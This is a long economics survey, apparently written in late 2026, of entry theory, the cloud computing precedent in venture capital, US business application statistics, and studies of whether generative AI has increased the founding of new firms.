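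In Salop's original model, free entry produces twice as many firms as would be best for customers and owners together, because a founder counts the customers she takes from rivals as a gain, although the rivals lose them. Gu and Wenzel show that with economies of scale, the number is more than twice the best one. Using a different model, Hopenhayn calculates that if excess firms halved the average size of US firms, GDP per head would fall by less than 2 per cent. Both the Salop and Hopenhayn calculations leave out innovation. An additional firm in Salop's model offers another variety of a familiar product, so the model fits a new accountancy practice better than a firm making a new kind of medical device.

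### Learning after entry

Salop's firms are identical, so no founder discovers that her firm was a mistake. *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium* (Hopenhayn, 1992) models a founder who pays an entry cost that she cannot recover and only then learns how productive her firm is. Productivity also changes over time, and owners close firms whose prospects no longer justify the fixed cost of staying open. Founders enter until the expected value of a new firm equals the entry cost. Entry and closure therefore continue even when the industry is stable. In US manufacturing, more than 40 per cent of firms disappeared over a typical five-year period, and new ones replaced them.

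A simplified version with one period shows what cheaper entry does. Suppose 30 per cent of new firms turn out strong and can earn $200,000, 30 per cent turn out middling and can earn $60,000, and 40 per cent turn out weak and can earn $20,000. Firms that operate must pay a fixed running cost of $50,000, so the weak ones close at once to avoid it. The expected value of entering is 0.3 × $150,000 + 0.3 × $10,000 = $48,000, so founders stop entering if entry also costs $48,000.

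Now AI cuts the entry cost to $33,000. More founders enter until competition has reduced earnings before the running cost by 20 per cent. Strong firms then earn $160,000, or $110,000 after the running cost, so entering is worth 0.3 × $110,000 = $33,000, which is no more than it costs. Middling firms, both new and established, earn $48,000 and can no longer cover the running cost, so they close too. The share of new firms that survive falls from 60 to 30 per cent.

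The result changes if AI makes firms cheaper to run as well as to start. With a running cost of $40,000, middling firms would survive, even though further entry would reduce earnings before that cost by 27 per cent instead of 20. It is therefore unclear from theory alone whether closures should rise. Marchesi and Tang found that after ChatGPT's release, new firms became more common in US industries more exposed to AI, while the rate at which firms dissolved did not change. However, their data end in the third quarter of 2023, less than a year after the release, so many weak firms would not have had time to close.

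Lucas and Hopenhayn also make different assumptions about what founders know. In Lucas's model, people know their own ability, so when founding becomes more attractive, the additional founders are less able than those who would have founded anyway. In Hopenhayn's model, people learn their ability only after entering, so the additional founders are as good on average as the earlier ones. Hombert, Schoar and colleagues tested a similar disagreement, between the selection and experimentation views, in France and found that the additional founders did about as well as earlier ones.

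### Founding a firm as an experiment

In Hopenhayn's model, founders pay the whole entry cost before they learn anything. Real founders can often learn something before spending that much, for example by showing customers a rough prototype. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, argue that ambitious entrepreneurship consists largely of such experiments, because nobody can work out in advance which products will succeed. Even professional investors predict badly. Among US startups that first received early-stage venture capital between 1985 and 2009, about 55 per cent lost money for their investors. Only 6 per cent returned more than five times the money invested, and these produced about half of the total return. At one successful venture capital firm, the scores that partners gave startups when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with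 the eventual returns.

Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1 per cent chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so nobody should pay for it. Now imagine a test that comes out positive one time in ten, and that a positive result raises the chance of success to 10 per cent. After a positive result, the project is worth $1,000 − $110 = $890, and after a negative one the investor can abandon it. Since the chance of a positive result is one in ten, the same project becomes a good investment if the test costs less than $89.

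The same reasoning works with figures closer to those of a small software firm. Suppose a test costs c and shows for certain whether an idea will work. If the idea will work, the founder spends K = $150,000 building the product, which is then worth V = $2 million. An idea with a chance of success p is worth testing if p × (V − K) exceeds c, that is, if p exceeds c/(V − K). When a test costs $100,000, the threshold is 100,000/1,850,000 = 5.4 per cent. When AI reduces the cost to $20,000, the threshold falls to 1.1 per cent.

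Suppose founders have 100 ideas with a 10 per cent chance of success and 400 with a 3 per cent chance. If tests are expensive, founders test only the 100 better ideas, and the expected success rate is 10 per cent. If the price falls enough for them to test all 500, the expected rate drops to 4.4 per cent.

| | Test costs $100,000 | Test costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas tested | 100 | 500 |
| Ideas that succeed | 10 | 22 |
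| Success rate among tested ideas | 10% | 4.4% |
| Total spent on tests | $10 million | $10 million |

For the same spending on tests, more than twice as many products reach the market, but the success rate falls by more than half. A researcher who looked only at the success rate would conclude that AI had harmed entrepreneurship. Her data would also depend on when founders register their firms. If they register before testing, she would see five times as many new firms and a much higher failure rate. If they wait for the result, she would see 22 new firms instead of 10, and all of them would succeed.

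*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) reports a pattern like the one in the table. Generative AI increased entry, mainly by solo founders and in activities that required little commitment, but the number of high-quality ventures did not rise in proportion. Cheaper testing could explain this, but so could a simple increase in weak ideas.

The effect of cheaper tasks depends on which part of a founder's work becomes cheaper. Halving the cost of building, from $150,000 to $75,000, lowers the chance of success needed to justify a $100,000 test only from 5.4 to 5.2 per cent, because the founder pays for building only after the test has succeeded. A cheaper prototype can therefore make many more ideas worth pursuing than cheaper bookkeeping for a finished business can. If no useful test exists, the founder must build the product to find out whether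 it works, and halving the building cost then lowers the required chance of success from 7.5 to 3.75 per cent.

Cheap tests also help founders who would have gone ahead anyway. An idea with a 40 per cent chance of success is worth $650,000 if the founder builds it untested, and $640,000 if she first buys a $100,000 test. At that price she will skip the test and risk wasting $150,000 on an idea that fails. If the test costs only $20,000, it raises the value of her idea to $720,000, so she buys it. If many founders had ideas this promising, the success rate among tested ideas could even rise.

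Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose every good idea passes a $20,000 test, but so do 20 per cent of the bad ones. The founder must now allow for the expense of building some products that fail, so the threshold becomes (20,000 + 0.2 × 150,000)/(1,850,000 + 0.2 × 150,000) = 2.7 per cent, and much of the benefit of the cheaper test is lost. Such errors are a serious concern with AI, because the easiest test is to ask a language model how customers would react, and the model may be wrong.

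Lu and colleagues collected evidence on how far AI makes testing cheaper. In one study of nine startups, AI reduced the cost of experiments, shortened the time from idea to test, and allowed founders to run several tests at once. Other studies found that AI can help design experiments, forecast their results and turn a product idea into an early digital prototype, even for people without technical skills. But founders also struggled with the amount of information AI produced. The time they spend interpreting it is part of c, the cost of a test, so c may fall by less than the price of a prototype does.

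Even a good prototype doesn't show whether strangers will pay for the product. Kerr and colleagues also point to indirect harms from failure, such as stigma, that can discourage founders from running even a very cheap test if it has a one-in-ten chance of success. And a good result is useful only if someone will finance the next stage.

The benefits also vary greatly between industries. Kerr and colleagues describe TerraPower, a nuclear energy startup that used supercomputers to simulate a new reactor. Without simulation, it would have had to build a complete power plant, costing several billion dollars, to learn whether its idea worked. But many ideas in renewable energy and cancer treatment remained slow and expensive to test. If AI mostly reduces the cost of testing software, it may draw founders towards software while doing little to help the fields where society most needs new products.

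### The precedent of cloud computing

The cost of testing an internet startup also fell suddenly in 2006, when Amazon Web Services began renting out storage and computing power in small amounts. Until then, startups had to buy servers before they knew whether anyone would use their product. Renting cost more per unit than owning, but a startup could wait until it had customers before paying for much capacity. The file-storage company Dropbox, for example, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers for years and moved to its own once it was large.

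*Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) studies how investors responded to cloud computing. It compares industries that gained from the technology, such as software and online retail, with industries that gained little, such as medical devices and semiconductors. The data cover 8,961 US startups that received their first venture capital between 2002 and 2010. In the industries that gained, the number of startups funded for the first time rose from about 375 a year before 2006 to more than 700 a year afterwards. In the others, it rose from about 350 to about 450.

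The model in that paper extends the earlier calculation to a test that leaves some uncertainty. An investor spends X on a first round. If the startup does well, the investor spends Y on a second round, and the startup then has a probability pₛ of being worth V. The first round is worth funding if its chance of success exceeds X/(pₛ × V − Y). In the paper's example, the first round costs $4 million, the second costs $10 million, and a startup that passes the first stage has a 40 per cent chance of selling for $100 million. The threshold is 4/(40 − 10) = 13.3 per cent. If the first round costs $2 million instead, the threshold falls to 6.7 per cent.

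First investments in the affected industries shrank by about 20 per cent on average. Investors made nearly twice as many a year as before, but gave follow-up funding to a smaller share. They also became less likely to join a startup's board, where they could supervise and advise the founders. Practitioners call this "spray and pray". By the third year after their first funding, surviving startups had raised as much in total as those in other industries. Cloud computing had therefore made it cheaper to find out whether a business would work, but not to run it at full size.

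The additional startups had younger and less experienced founders, and more of them failed. Investors might have been funding worse companies, or they might have been funding long shots, which are unlikely to succeed but worth as much as other startups if they do. To distinguish the two, Ewens and colleagues measured how much a startup's value rose between its first and second funding rounds. A startup with a 20 per cent chance of passing the first stage should rise fivefold in value when it passes, while one with a 10 per cent chance should rise tenfold, because its success is more surprising. A startup that is worth less but just as likely to pass should not show a larger rise.

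Among startups that raised a second round, the increase in value was 15 to 20 per cent larger in the affected industries after 2006. Startups that investors eventually sold or listed on a stock market also brought in more for each dollar invested. Startups with a small chance of a large success therefore seem to explain much of the growth. This is encouraging for generative AI, because a higher failure rate can accompany better results among the most successful startups. But the inexperienced founders who most needed guidance received less of it from their investors. Accelerators, which train groups of new founders for a fixed period, provided some of the missing guidance.

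Smartphones and free software also made some startups cheaper in these years. Ewens and colleagues excluded companies connected with mobile apps and found similar results. They also found that investment in the other industries, such as biotechnology, did not fall as software grew, although those industries' share of new startups shrank.

### The Chicago evidence on cheaper experiments

*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, tests whether cheaper experiments can explain the effect of generative AI. Its main tool is an AI Assistance Score, which estimates how much AI can help with a founder's early tasks in each industry. The score comes from large language models that processed entrepreneurship handbooks, business guides and case studies, and was checked against an original survey of 582 new US entrepreneurs.

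The score avoids a weakness of ordinary exposure measures, which describe the work of employees in established firms. AI can do little of the work of a restaurant's cooks and waiters, but someone planning a restaurant still has to study the market, write a business plan and compare suppliers. Using language models to estimate what language models are good for risks some circularity, which is why the survey is important. Handbooks also describe how people should start a business, and founders may do it quite differently.

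After the release of ChatGPT, the number of new firms grew by over 10 per cent more in industries where AI could help founders more. The dissertation then compares three possible reasons:

- Cheaper experimentation would have its largest effect in industries where founders need to try things out before they know what works. The increase was in fact concentrated in industries where experimentation was critical and AI could help with it.
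- Capital reallocation would mean that money moved towards industries suited to AI and paid for the additional firms. The dissertation found no evidence of this.
- Skill-gap bridging would mean that AI supplied abilities that founders lacked. The dissertation found no evidence of this either.

Edward Lazear's theory of entrepreneurship, which the economists Yan and Zhou discuss in their work on AI, holds that founders need a balanced set of skills because they do many jobs at once, while specialists do better as employees. On this view, a tool that can draft a contract and write code should help specialists most. *AI as "Co-founder"* interprets its Chinese results in this way. It describes generative AI as a source of knowledge about an industry and about management, and finds that small firms with few resources account for most of the additional entry.

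The disagreement may be partly about definitions. A nurse who uses AI to program a prototype fills a gap in her skills and also tests her idea more cheaply, because she would otherwise have paid a programmer. An industry-level study can hardly separate the two. It may also miss an effect that is too small or too unevenly spread to appear in industry averages, so a lack of evidence for a mechanism does not show that it is absent. The Chinese study instead compares small areas within cities, and founders in China may face different obstacles. The dissertation gives good reason to think that experimentation matters, but weaker reason to dismiss skills.

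The dissertation also found that the new firms were more likely to survive and grew faster, which fits poorly with the idea that cheaper tests only bring in weak ventures. This result could fit the model if most founders test their ideas before they create a firm, because those whose ideas fail would never be counted.

Marchesi and Tang ran a closely related project, also at the University of Chicago. Their AI Task Exposure score measures how much AI can complement an industry's tasks, and they compared the growth of new firms across the whole range of scores instead of dividing industries into two groups. They still found an increase in new firms when they grouped industries more broadly or more narrowly. They had listed six possible mechanisms but were still testing them. Both projects cover the same event in the same country with similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than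 two independent findings would be.

### How venture capital responded to generative AI

If AI makes it cheaper to test a startup, investors should behave somewhat as they did after 2006. Gupta and colleagues examined this using 15,830 first-round investments made by 8,208 venture capital firms between 2020 and 2024. They estimated each investor's exposure from the industries and states where it had invested before ChatGPT's release, then compared investors above the median with the rest.

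After the release, the more exposed investors made 7 per cent more first investments than they otherwise would have (roughly 8 per cent in the paper's detailed results), and these investments were 12 per cent smaller. Their total value fell slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from no change. Investors seem to have spread about the same amount of money over more startups, which agrees with the Chicago finding that a movement of capital does not explain the additional firms.

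| | Cloud computing, from 2006 | Generative AI, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What became cheaper | Servers and storage, mainly before a startup had customers | Staff time, both before and after the first sale |
| Size of first investments | About 20% smaller | 12% smaller |
| Number of first investments | Nearly twice as many per investor | 7% more per investor |
| Total money | No difference in what surviving startups had raised by the third year | No significant change in the value of first investments |

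The figures for the number of investments are not directly comparable. "Nearly twice as many" compares the affected industries before and after 2006, whereas the 7 per cent is relative to less exposed investors. But the number of startups receiving a first investment still grew by about 45 per cent relative to other industries after cloud computing arrived, so the response to AI was much smaller. This may be partly because nearly all venture capital firms invest in businesses that can use AI, so the more and less exposed investors differ less. The data also end in 2024, when AI systems could do far less of a founder's work than they can in late 2026.

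Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, if they made the more exposed investors especially cautious in 2022 and 2023. Gupta and colleagues allowed for different trends among older and larger investors. Higher rates could explain smaller investments, but they would not normally lead investors to make more of them, so the combination fits cheaper experimentation better.

Gupta and colleagues expect better results from AI than from cloud computing because AI continues to save labour as a startup grows. They found that existing startups with more exposure to AI cut staff but raised more money and were more likely to reach later funding rounds. However, those startups were founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT could have influenced the decision to start them. The findings therefore show that AI can help existing firms, but not whether the additional ventures of 2023 and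 2024 are risky bets with large potential payoffs or merely weaker businesses. Researchers could find out by repeating Ewens and colleagues' comparison of first- and second-round values once enough of the newer startups have raised money again.

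## New business filings in the United States since 2022

US business applications have risen in two steps since 2019, one before the release of ChatGPT and one more than two years after it. Applications averaged 292,344 a month in 2018 and 2019, according to Duprey's *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (2026). The first step came in the summer of 2020. High-propensity applications, whose features suggest the business will hire employees, fell to 79,254 in April 2020 and more than doubled to 184,256 in July, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *High-Propensity Business Applications* (2026). *New Business Formation is Surging–Again* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, attributes the jump to pandemic changes in work, shopping and logistics.

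Total applications levelled off at 5.1 to 5.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Applications* (2026). Monthly applications then rose again, from a low of 385,555 in January 2025 to 575,501 in July 2026. Duprey counts seven consecutive months above 500,000 up to October.

In figures published on 12 November 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau counted 501,609 business applications for October, 6.0 per cent fewer than in September (Nordqvist, *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*, 2026). Only 34,131 of the applicants gave a date for paying their first wages (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Applications with Planned Wages*, 2026). The Bureau expects 27,867 of the applicants to become employers within four quarters (U.S. Census Bureau, *Spliced Business Formations Within Four Quarters*, 2026).

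A separate count of company registrations with the 50 states has also risen. Registered Agents, a firm that sells registration services, counted 553,918 in July 2026, 6 per cent more than a year earlier and 21 per cent more than in July 2024, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *Vital signs* (2026). The tax form is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, although many registered companies may never trade.

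### More applicants, fewer hiring plans

The table gives monthly averages calculated from these series. The total for 2026 is approximate because the Bureau keeps revising it.

| Period | All applications | High-propensity | Planned wages | Employer firms within four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 292,000 | 111,000 | 41,000 | 24,200 |
| 2021 | 451,000 | 154,000 | 53,000 | 26,400 |
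| 2022 | 424,000 | 143,000 | 48,000 | 24,800 |
| 2023 | 457,000 | 153,000 | 52,000 | 24,300 |
| 2024 | 434,000 | 142,000 | 46,000 | 24,100 (projected) |
| 2025 | 468,000 | 139,000 | 41,000 | 24,600 (projected) |
| January–October 2026 | about 525,000 | 147,000 | 36,000 | 28,200 (projected) |

Between 2024 and 2026, total applications grew by about 91,000 a month, but high-propensity applications grew by only 5,000. Applications with planned wages fell by 22 per cent, and October's figure was the lowest since the series began in 2004, apart from March and April 2020. However, projected employer firms rose by 17 per cent, so not every sign of future hiring has weakened.

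It is unclear why the projection rose while fewer applicants planned to pay wages, and there are reasons to distrust both series. The U.S. Census Bureau now has actual formations for everyone who applied in 2023. Its *Projected Business Formations Within Four Quarters* (2026) overestimates the figure for that year by about 4 per cent, but underestimates the 2019 figure by 14 per cent. Applicants have become less likely to hire than the Bureau's model assumes. If the overestimate has grown to 16 per cent by 2026, employer formations have not risen since 2023.

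Planned wages can also be a misleading guide to how many employer firms will form. The number of applicants who gave a wage date jumped from 50,279 in August 2023 to 62,492 in September, yet September's applicants went on to found slightly fewer employer firms than August's. Much of the recent fall happened between July and September 2025. Founders are unlikely to have discovered so suddenly that AI could replace their first employee, so a change in who was applying, or in how they completed the form, may be partly responsible.

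The gap between applications and employers also predates generative AI. There were 56 per cent more applications in 2023 than in 2018–2019, but they produced almost exactly the same number of employer firms. The share of applicants who became employers within a year fell from 8.3 to 5.3 per cent, and was already 5.9 per cent for those who applied in 2021. The number of applicants who gave a planned date for first paying wages had also fallen much earlier, from about 77,000 a month in 2006. Some recent applicants may take longer than a year to hire. The Bureau's eight-quarter series would capture many of them, but most of its figures for the period since ChatGPT's release are still projections.

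### Why official sources disagree about new establishments

John O'Trakoun, an economist at the Richmond Fed, is more optimistic about the surge. In *Application Accepted* (2026), he notes that applications have historically moved closely with births of private-sector establishments (single places of business, of which one firm can have many). He concludes that the rise since early 2025 will probably lead to new businesses, but his data on births end in the second quarter of 2025, before most of the rise in applications.

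The count of establishments itself depends on which agency does the counting. Since the 1990s, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has reported much faster growth in establishments with employees than the Census Bureau has, and by 2023 the gap had reached roughly 1.6 million. Cao, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *New U.S. Business Establishments*, linked the two agencies' records to find out why. They identified two main causes:

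- The BLS covers a large and growing number of employers that provide services to elderly people and people with disabilities, while the Census Bureau leaves them out.
- Many firms have substantially more establishments in the BLS records than in the Census Bureau's.

The second cause is easy to mistake for entrepreneurship. Suppose one agency lists all ten branches of a chain of clinics and the other lists only four. If the chain opens two more and only the first agency records them, that agency reports two new establishments and the other reports none, although nobody has founded a firm. The first cause involves real employers, but an ageing population probably explains their growth better than AI does. A researcher who used the BLS figures to show that recent applications had produced new firms could therefore be counting carers and extra branches. Cao and colleagues found that the discrepancies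 also substantially affect measured establishment sizes, which matters for research on whether new firms are getting smaller.

### Online shops and repeat applicants

Retail accounted for 65.3 per cent of the increase in total business applications in 2025, according to Williams (2026) in *Small Business Economic Bulletin*, a publication of the US Small Business Administration. Retail applications averaged 95,855 a month that year, compared with 78,063 in 2021–2024. Outside retail, applications were less than 3 per cent higher than in the previous four years.

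The 65 per cent covers all retail, including ordinary shops, but other evidence suggests that online sellers accounted for much of it. When the Bureau removed internet-sales applications from the high-propensity series, its figure for September 2025 fell from 197,091 to 140,816, and its count of corporate applications for November 2025 fell from 81,014 to 43,555. Other revisions also affected these figures, but tens of thousands of the corporations applying each month seem to have planned to sell online.

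Some new applicants may have been in business already. Tax changes pushed people who sell through sites such as Etsy and eBay to register formally, according to Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom*. Someone who has sold candles on Etsy for five years would then appear as a new applicant.

Foreign sellers and fraudulent or duplicate applications could also inflate the total, but there is little evidence on how much. The U.S. Census Bureau excludes applications from outside the 50 states and the District of Columbia, and those it cannot place in a county. This should remove sellers who give a foreign address, but perhaps not those who use the address of an agent in the United States. Since 2019, companies have not been able to use their own tax numbers to obtain others, according to the Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, November 2025* (2025). But one person can still apply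 for several companies, and the Bureau does not receive the part of the form that identifies the responsible person. None of its published series separates foreign, repeat or fraudulent applicants.

Retail contributed less to the growth in applications in 2026. In June, total applications were about 90,000 above the monthly average for 2021–2024, and retail accounted for only about a fifth of the difference. Part of the change may be artificial, because the U.S. Census Bureau had meanwhile updated its industry codes. The next table adds figures from the Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) to O'Trakoun's comparison with the previous decade, and uses the updated codes for both months of 2026.

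| Industry | Monthly average, 2010–2019 | February 2026 | June 2026 | Change, February to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 33,515 | 76,926 | 97,096 | +26% |
| Professional services | 33,700 | 74,748 | 82,990 | +11% |
| Information | 5,297 | 10,974 | 12,999 | +18% |
| Finance and insurance | 12,624 | 19,974 | 19,512 | −2% |
| Construction | 24,025 | 47,959 | 48,933 | +2% |
| Transportation and warehousing | 14,623 | 33,371 | 34,512 | +3% |
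| Accommodation and food services | 13,282 | 27,903 | 28,777 | +3% |

Applications have roughly doubled compared with the 2010s in construction, transport and restaurants, as well as in information and professional services. Generative AI cannot do the physical work of building or delivery, so it is a poor explanation for the long rise as a whole. Growth in early 2026 was narrower. Applications grew quickly in information and professional services, as one would expect if AI were encouraging founders, but not in finance. Retail's increase is exaggerated because its applications had fallen by 30 per cent in February alone.

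### Remote work and second incomes

Remote work may help explain why applications stayed high after 2020. People who work at home can use the time they once spent commuting to run a small business. But remote work had spread well before the second rise began, so it could explain that rise only if it had changed again around 2025.

Weak consumer confidence fits the timing better. The University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index fell from 53.6 in October 2025 to 48.0 a year later, although unemployment was only 4.1 per cent. Duprey suggests that people who have jobs but fear losing them are cheaply building a second source of income, which would explain why so few applicants plan to pay wages. However, Duprey infers this from national averages, and the tax form does not record whether applicants are worried about their jobs.

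Bank of America Institute's *A new generation of business formation* (2026) offers some indirect support. The bank identified customers who had paid a state office to register a company. People born after 1995 made about 66 per cent more of these payments in the year to June 2026 than in the year before. Nearly a quarter of these founders came from lower-income households, compared with just under a fifth in June 2020. The institute suggests that young people facing a difficult labour market may see a business as another way to earn and advance.

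Some of the shift towards younger founders since 2020 is due to ageing, since the oldest people in this group were only about 24 in 2020. Ageing can hardly explain growth of 66 per cent in a single year, but the bank may also have gained young customers. Its data exclude people who register through another company, as many online sellers probably do. The data also do not show whether a graduate started a business after failing to find a job or after turning one down.

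### The case for AI

In June 2026, Nasdaq published an analysis linking the surge to generative AI and coding agents, programs that can write and test software with little supervision. It found that applications from one-person firms had risen by more than 20 per cent since early 2025, while those from firms likely to hire employees were largely flat. Axios reports that nearly half of the growth in solo applications came from industries that use AI heavily, such as technology, finance and professional services.

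Michael Normyle, who wrote the analysis, told the brokerage Interactive Brokers that his research is based on the Census Bureau's application data, which do not record whether applicants used AI. The "solo" category covers businesses that do not expect to hire soon, so it would include three partners who share the work and employ nobody.

Measuring from January 2025 also makes the growth look larger, because applications were unusually low that month. Total applications in October 2026 were 30 per cent above January 2025 but only 16 per cent above the 2024 average. Nasdaq's finding that nearly half of the growth came from industries that use AI heavily also leaves more than half from other industries. The finding still deserves some weight, because information, finance and professional services together made up only about 22 per cent of all applications in June 2026. If Nasdaq's group is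 not much wider than these three, its share of the growth was far larger than its share of applications.

The Bank of America Institute found that the gap between all business applications and those with planned wages was widest in the information sector, which includes software publishers. One would expect AI to replace early employees there first. The institute concludes that AI may be making it easier to form a business, but does not consider it a proven cause of wider productivity gains among small firms.

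Comparisons with other countries could help test whether AI explains the surge, since founders there can buy the same AI subscriptions. Axios (2026) describes the surge as helping to set the US economy apart from the rest of the world's. If so, AI can be only part of the explanation, and American tax rules, online marketplaces or job prospects must also matter. A direct comparison is difficult because a US application for a tax number differs from a company registration in countries such as France or Britain.

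Two years after ChatGPT's release, total applications were lower than in 2021, so if AI raised the national total, most of the increase probably came from the more capable tools of 2025 and 2026. AI may still have had an earlier effect that the total doesn't show, because it could have encouraged founders in some industries while higher interest rates or the end of pandemic demand discouraged others.

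The totals are even less useful for separating the effect of AI from that of job insecurity, since both may contribute to the same application. For example, an office worker who fears a layoff might use AI to set up a consultancy that she could not otherwise have afforded to start.

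## Whether generative AI caused more firms to be founded

Three US studies and one Chinese study compared industries or places that AI affects to different degrees, and found that the number of new firms rose more where AI could help more. The Chicago dissertation also estimates an increase, of over 10 per cent. The estimates vary widely, partly because the studies count different things. Much else changed around the time of ChatGPT's release, often in the same industries and places.

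### Industries ranked by what people ask Claude to do

*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) measures each industry's exposure to AI from records of what people asked AI to do, whereas most measures describe what AI could do in principle. Anthropic publishes the share of queries to its language model, Claude, that concern each of about 19,000 work tasks. Bena and colleagues combined the December 2024 figures into scores for occupations, then averaged these across each industry's workforce. Software scored high, car making and health care in the middle, and mining and delivery services low. They then compared industries above the median score with those below it.

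This dividing line is crude. The median score is only 0.004, so an industry with very little AI use can fall in the exposed half alongside industries that score more than ten times as high. The queries also date from two years after ChatGPT's release. If an industry was booming for other reasons, its many new firms may have sent Claude more queries and so raised its score. This is probably a minor problem, because industries rank similarly on measures of what AI could do. Scores based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot also gave similar results.

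### Why one study gives both 3.8 and over 20 per cent

Bena and colleagues first used the Census Bureau's monthly business applications for about 20 broad sectors, from January 2020 to April 2025. They counted the months after August 2022 as the AI period, because the image generator Stable Diffusion came out that month. Applications grew 3.8 per cent more in the exposed sectors than in the others. The difference was also 3.8 per cent for high-propensity applications, 5.5 per cent for applications from corporations, and about 6 per cent for the Bureau's projections of employer firms.

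They then used Data Axle, a commercial directory of US businesses, to count new single-location firms in each year from 2020 to 2024. The directory let them compare 286 detailed industries. After 2022, the number of new firms grew by over 20 per cent more in the exposed industries.

Finer industry categories probably explain part of the difference. For example, the professional services sector combines software designers with vets and photographers, so comparing whole sectors blurs the contrast between exposed and unexposed work. How the study measures growth also matters. For each industry and year, Bena and colleagues took the logarithm of one plus the number of new firms, and gave every industry equal weight. The made-up example below shows how these choices can affect measured growth.

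| | New firms before | New firms after | Growth in firms | Change in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small industry | 2 | 3 | 50% | 0.29 |
| Large industry | 600 | 612 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Both | 602 | 615 | 2.2% | 0.15 on average, or about 17% |

The total grows by 2.2 per cent, but the average industry appears to grow by 17 per cent. Small industries are common in the real data, where half of the industry-years had seven new firms or fewer and 22 per cent had none. The chance that an exposed industry had any new firms rose by 11 percentage points relative to the others. Since a move from no new firms to one adds 0.69 to the logarithm, such moves could account for over a third of the estimate. The figure of over 20 per cent therefore describes a typical industry and should not be applied to the national number of new firms.

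The directory also seems to miss most new firms. The study's averages imply about 18,000 new firms a year, while the Census Bureau records almost 300,000 new employer firms from a year's applications. A directory may take years to list a new business. If it lists software consultancies sooner than cleaning companies, the most recent years will show faster growth in software even if founders in both industries were equally active.

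Both estimates are imprecise. Their standard errors imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 1 to 7 per cent for applications and 4 to 47 per cent for firms in the directory. The intervals overlap, so the two results do not contradict each other.

In further checks, Bena and colleagues found no systematic difference in trends before the autumn of 2022. The effect did not change when they allowed industries with many pandemic closures to follow separate trends, and it grew when they left out 2020. They also found that signs of AI use among startups had risen most in the exposed categories. This makes it more plausible that AI was involved, although a founder who uses ChatGPT might have started the same firm without it.

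### An effect that faded and came back

Gallacher measured exposure to AI with an index that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021, so ChatGPT cannot have influenced it. The index runs from about −2 for agriculture to 2 for finance. Across 19 sectors, each additional point was associated with 15 percentage points more growth in business applications between October 2022 and March 2026.

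Gallacher also estimated the relationship separately for each month. Applications grew faster in exposed sectors in a few months of early 2023, but the difference faded for about a year. It returned in April 2024. From May 2024 until the data end in March 2026, it was statistically significant every month and tended to grow.

Gallacher suggests that founders experimented with ChatGPT at first, took time to absorb it, and responded again as adoption broadened and the models improved. AI agents that can carry out several steps of work may have contributed, but coding agents came into wide use only in 2025. They could help explain why the effect kept growing, but are unlikely to explain why it returned in spring 2024. The brief rise in early 2023 may also be due to layoffs at large technology companies, which were cutting tens of thousands of jobs at the time. Some of the people laid off may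 have set up as consultants.

Bena and colleagues used the same Census data but describe an effect that emerged in late 2022 and strengthened over time. They plotted projected employer firms instead of applications and ranked sectors differently. Even so, the disagreement makes it risky to draw strong conclusions from the pattern in 2023.

When Gallacher replaced the monthly estimates with a single average for the whole period after the release, the result was no longer significant. Each index point was associated with 4.9 per cent more applications, with a standard error of 5.3. Gallacher attributes this to the weak early months, which dilute the later effect. Another reason is probably that this regression uses data back to 2004, and many unrelated changes affected the sectors over those years.

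Gallacher repeated the analysis with other Census series. The paper mislabels one of them, CBA, as "corrected" applications and describes it as free of filings that are unlikely to produce an employer. The Census Bureau defines CBA as applications from corporations, so the positive result for this series shows only that corporate applications grew faster in exposed sectors. High-propensity applications and applications with planned wages are better tests of whether serious applicants increased. Their growth rates rose by about 12 and 11 percentage points per index point, respectively, although the high-propensity result was only weakly significant. Gallacher found no significant effect when comparing states instead of industries.

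### Startups in investors' databases

Most business applications come from people who will never seek outside investors. Gupta and colleagues studied a more ambitious group, startups listed in the databases Crunchbase and PitchBook. They divided the country into 8,665 markets, each combining one industry category with one state, and followed them from July 2021 to February 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the number of startups founded per quarter rose by about 6 per cent more in markets with above-median exposure than in the rest. The paper calls this the effect on a "fully exposed" market, but its equation compares the more exposed half of markets with the less exposed half.

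The study covers thousands of markets, so no single one can drive the result. But the markets are not fully independent of one another, because exposure depends largely on the industry. A software boom, for example, would raise the number of startups in dozens of states at once. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they could include fewer detailed controls here than in their analysis of existing startups, where they compared firms in the same industry and quarter.

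The databases' coverage may also have changed. Firms are easier to find when they have an investor, and investors more exposed to AI were by then making more but smaller first investments. The number of startups listed could therefore rise because more of them received a little money, even if the number of people founding firms did not.

### Neighbourhoods in Chinese cities

The Chinese study, *AI as "Co-founder"*, compares places instead of industries. It divides the country into 166,156 hexagonal cells of about 5 square kilometres and counts company registrations in each cell and quarter from 2021 to 2024, a total of 12.8 million excluding household businesses. A cell counts as high-AI if someone there applied for an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, which is true of 10,183 cells, or 6 per cent.

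The patents are a proxy for local people with AI skills, who may be quicker to use generative AI. Comparing cells in the same city and quarter excludes any change that affected the whole city equally. After 2022, high-AI cells gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells. Multiplied by 10,183 cells and eight quarters, this comes to about 410,000 firms, or 6.0 per cent of all registrations in the period. Registrations of small firms rose by 7.7 per cell, while those of large firms fell by 3.1.

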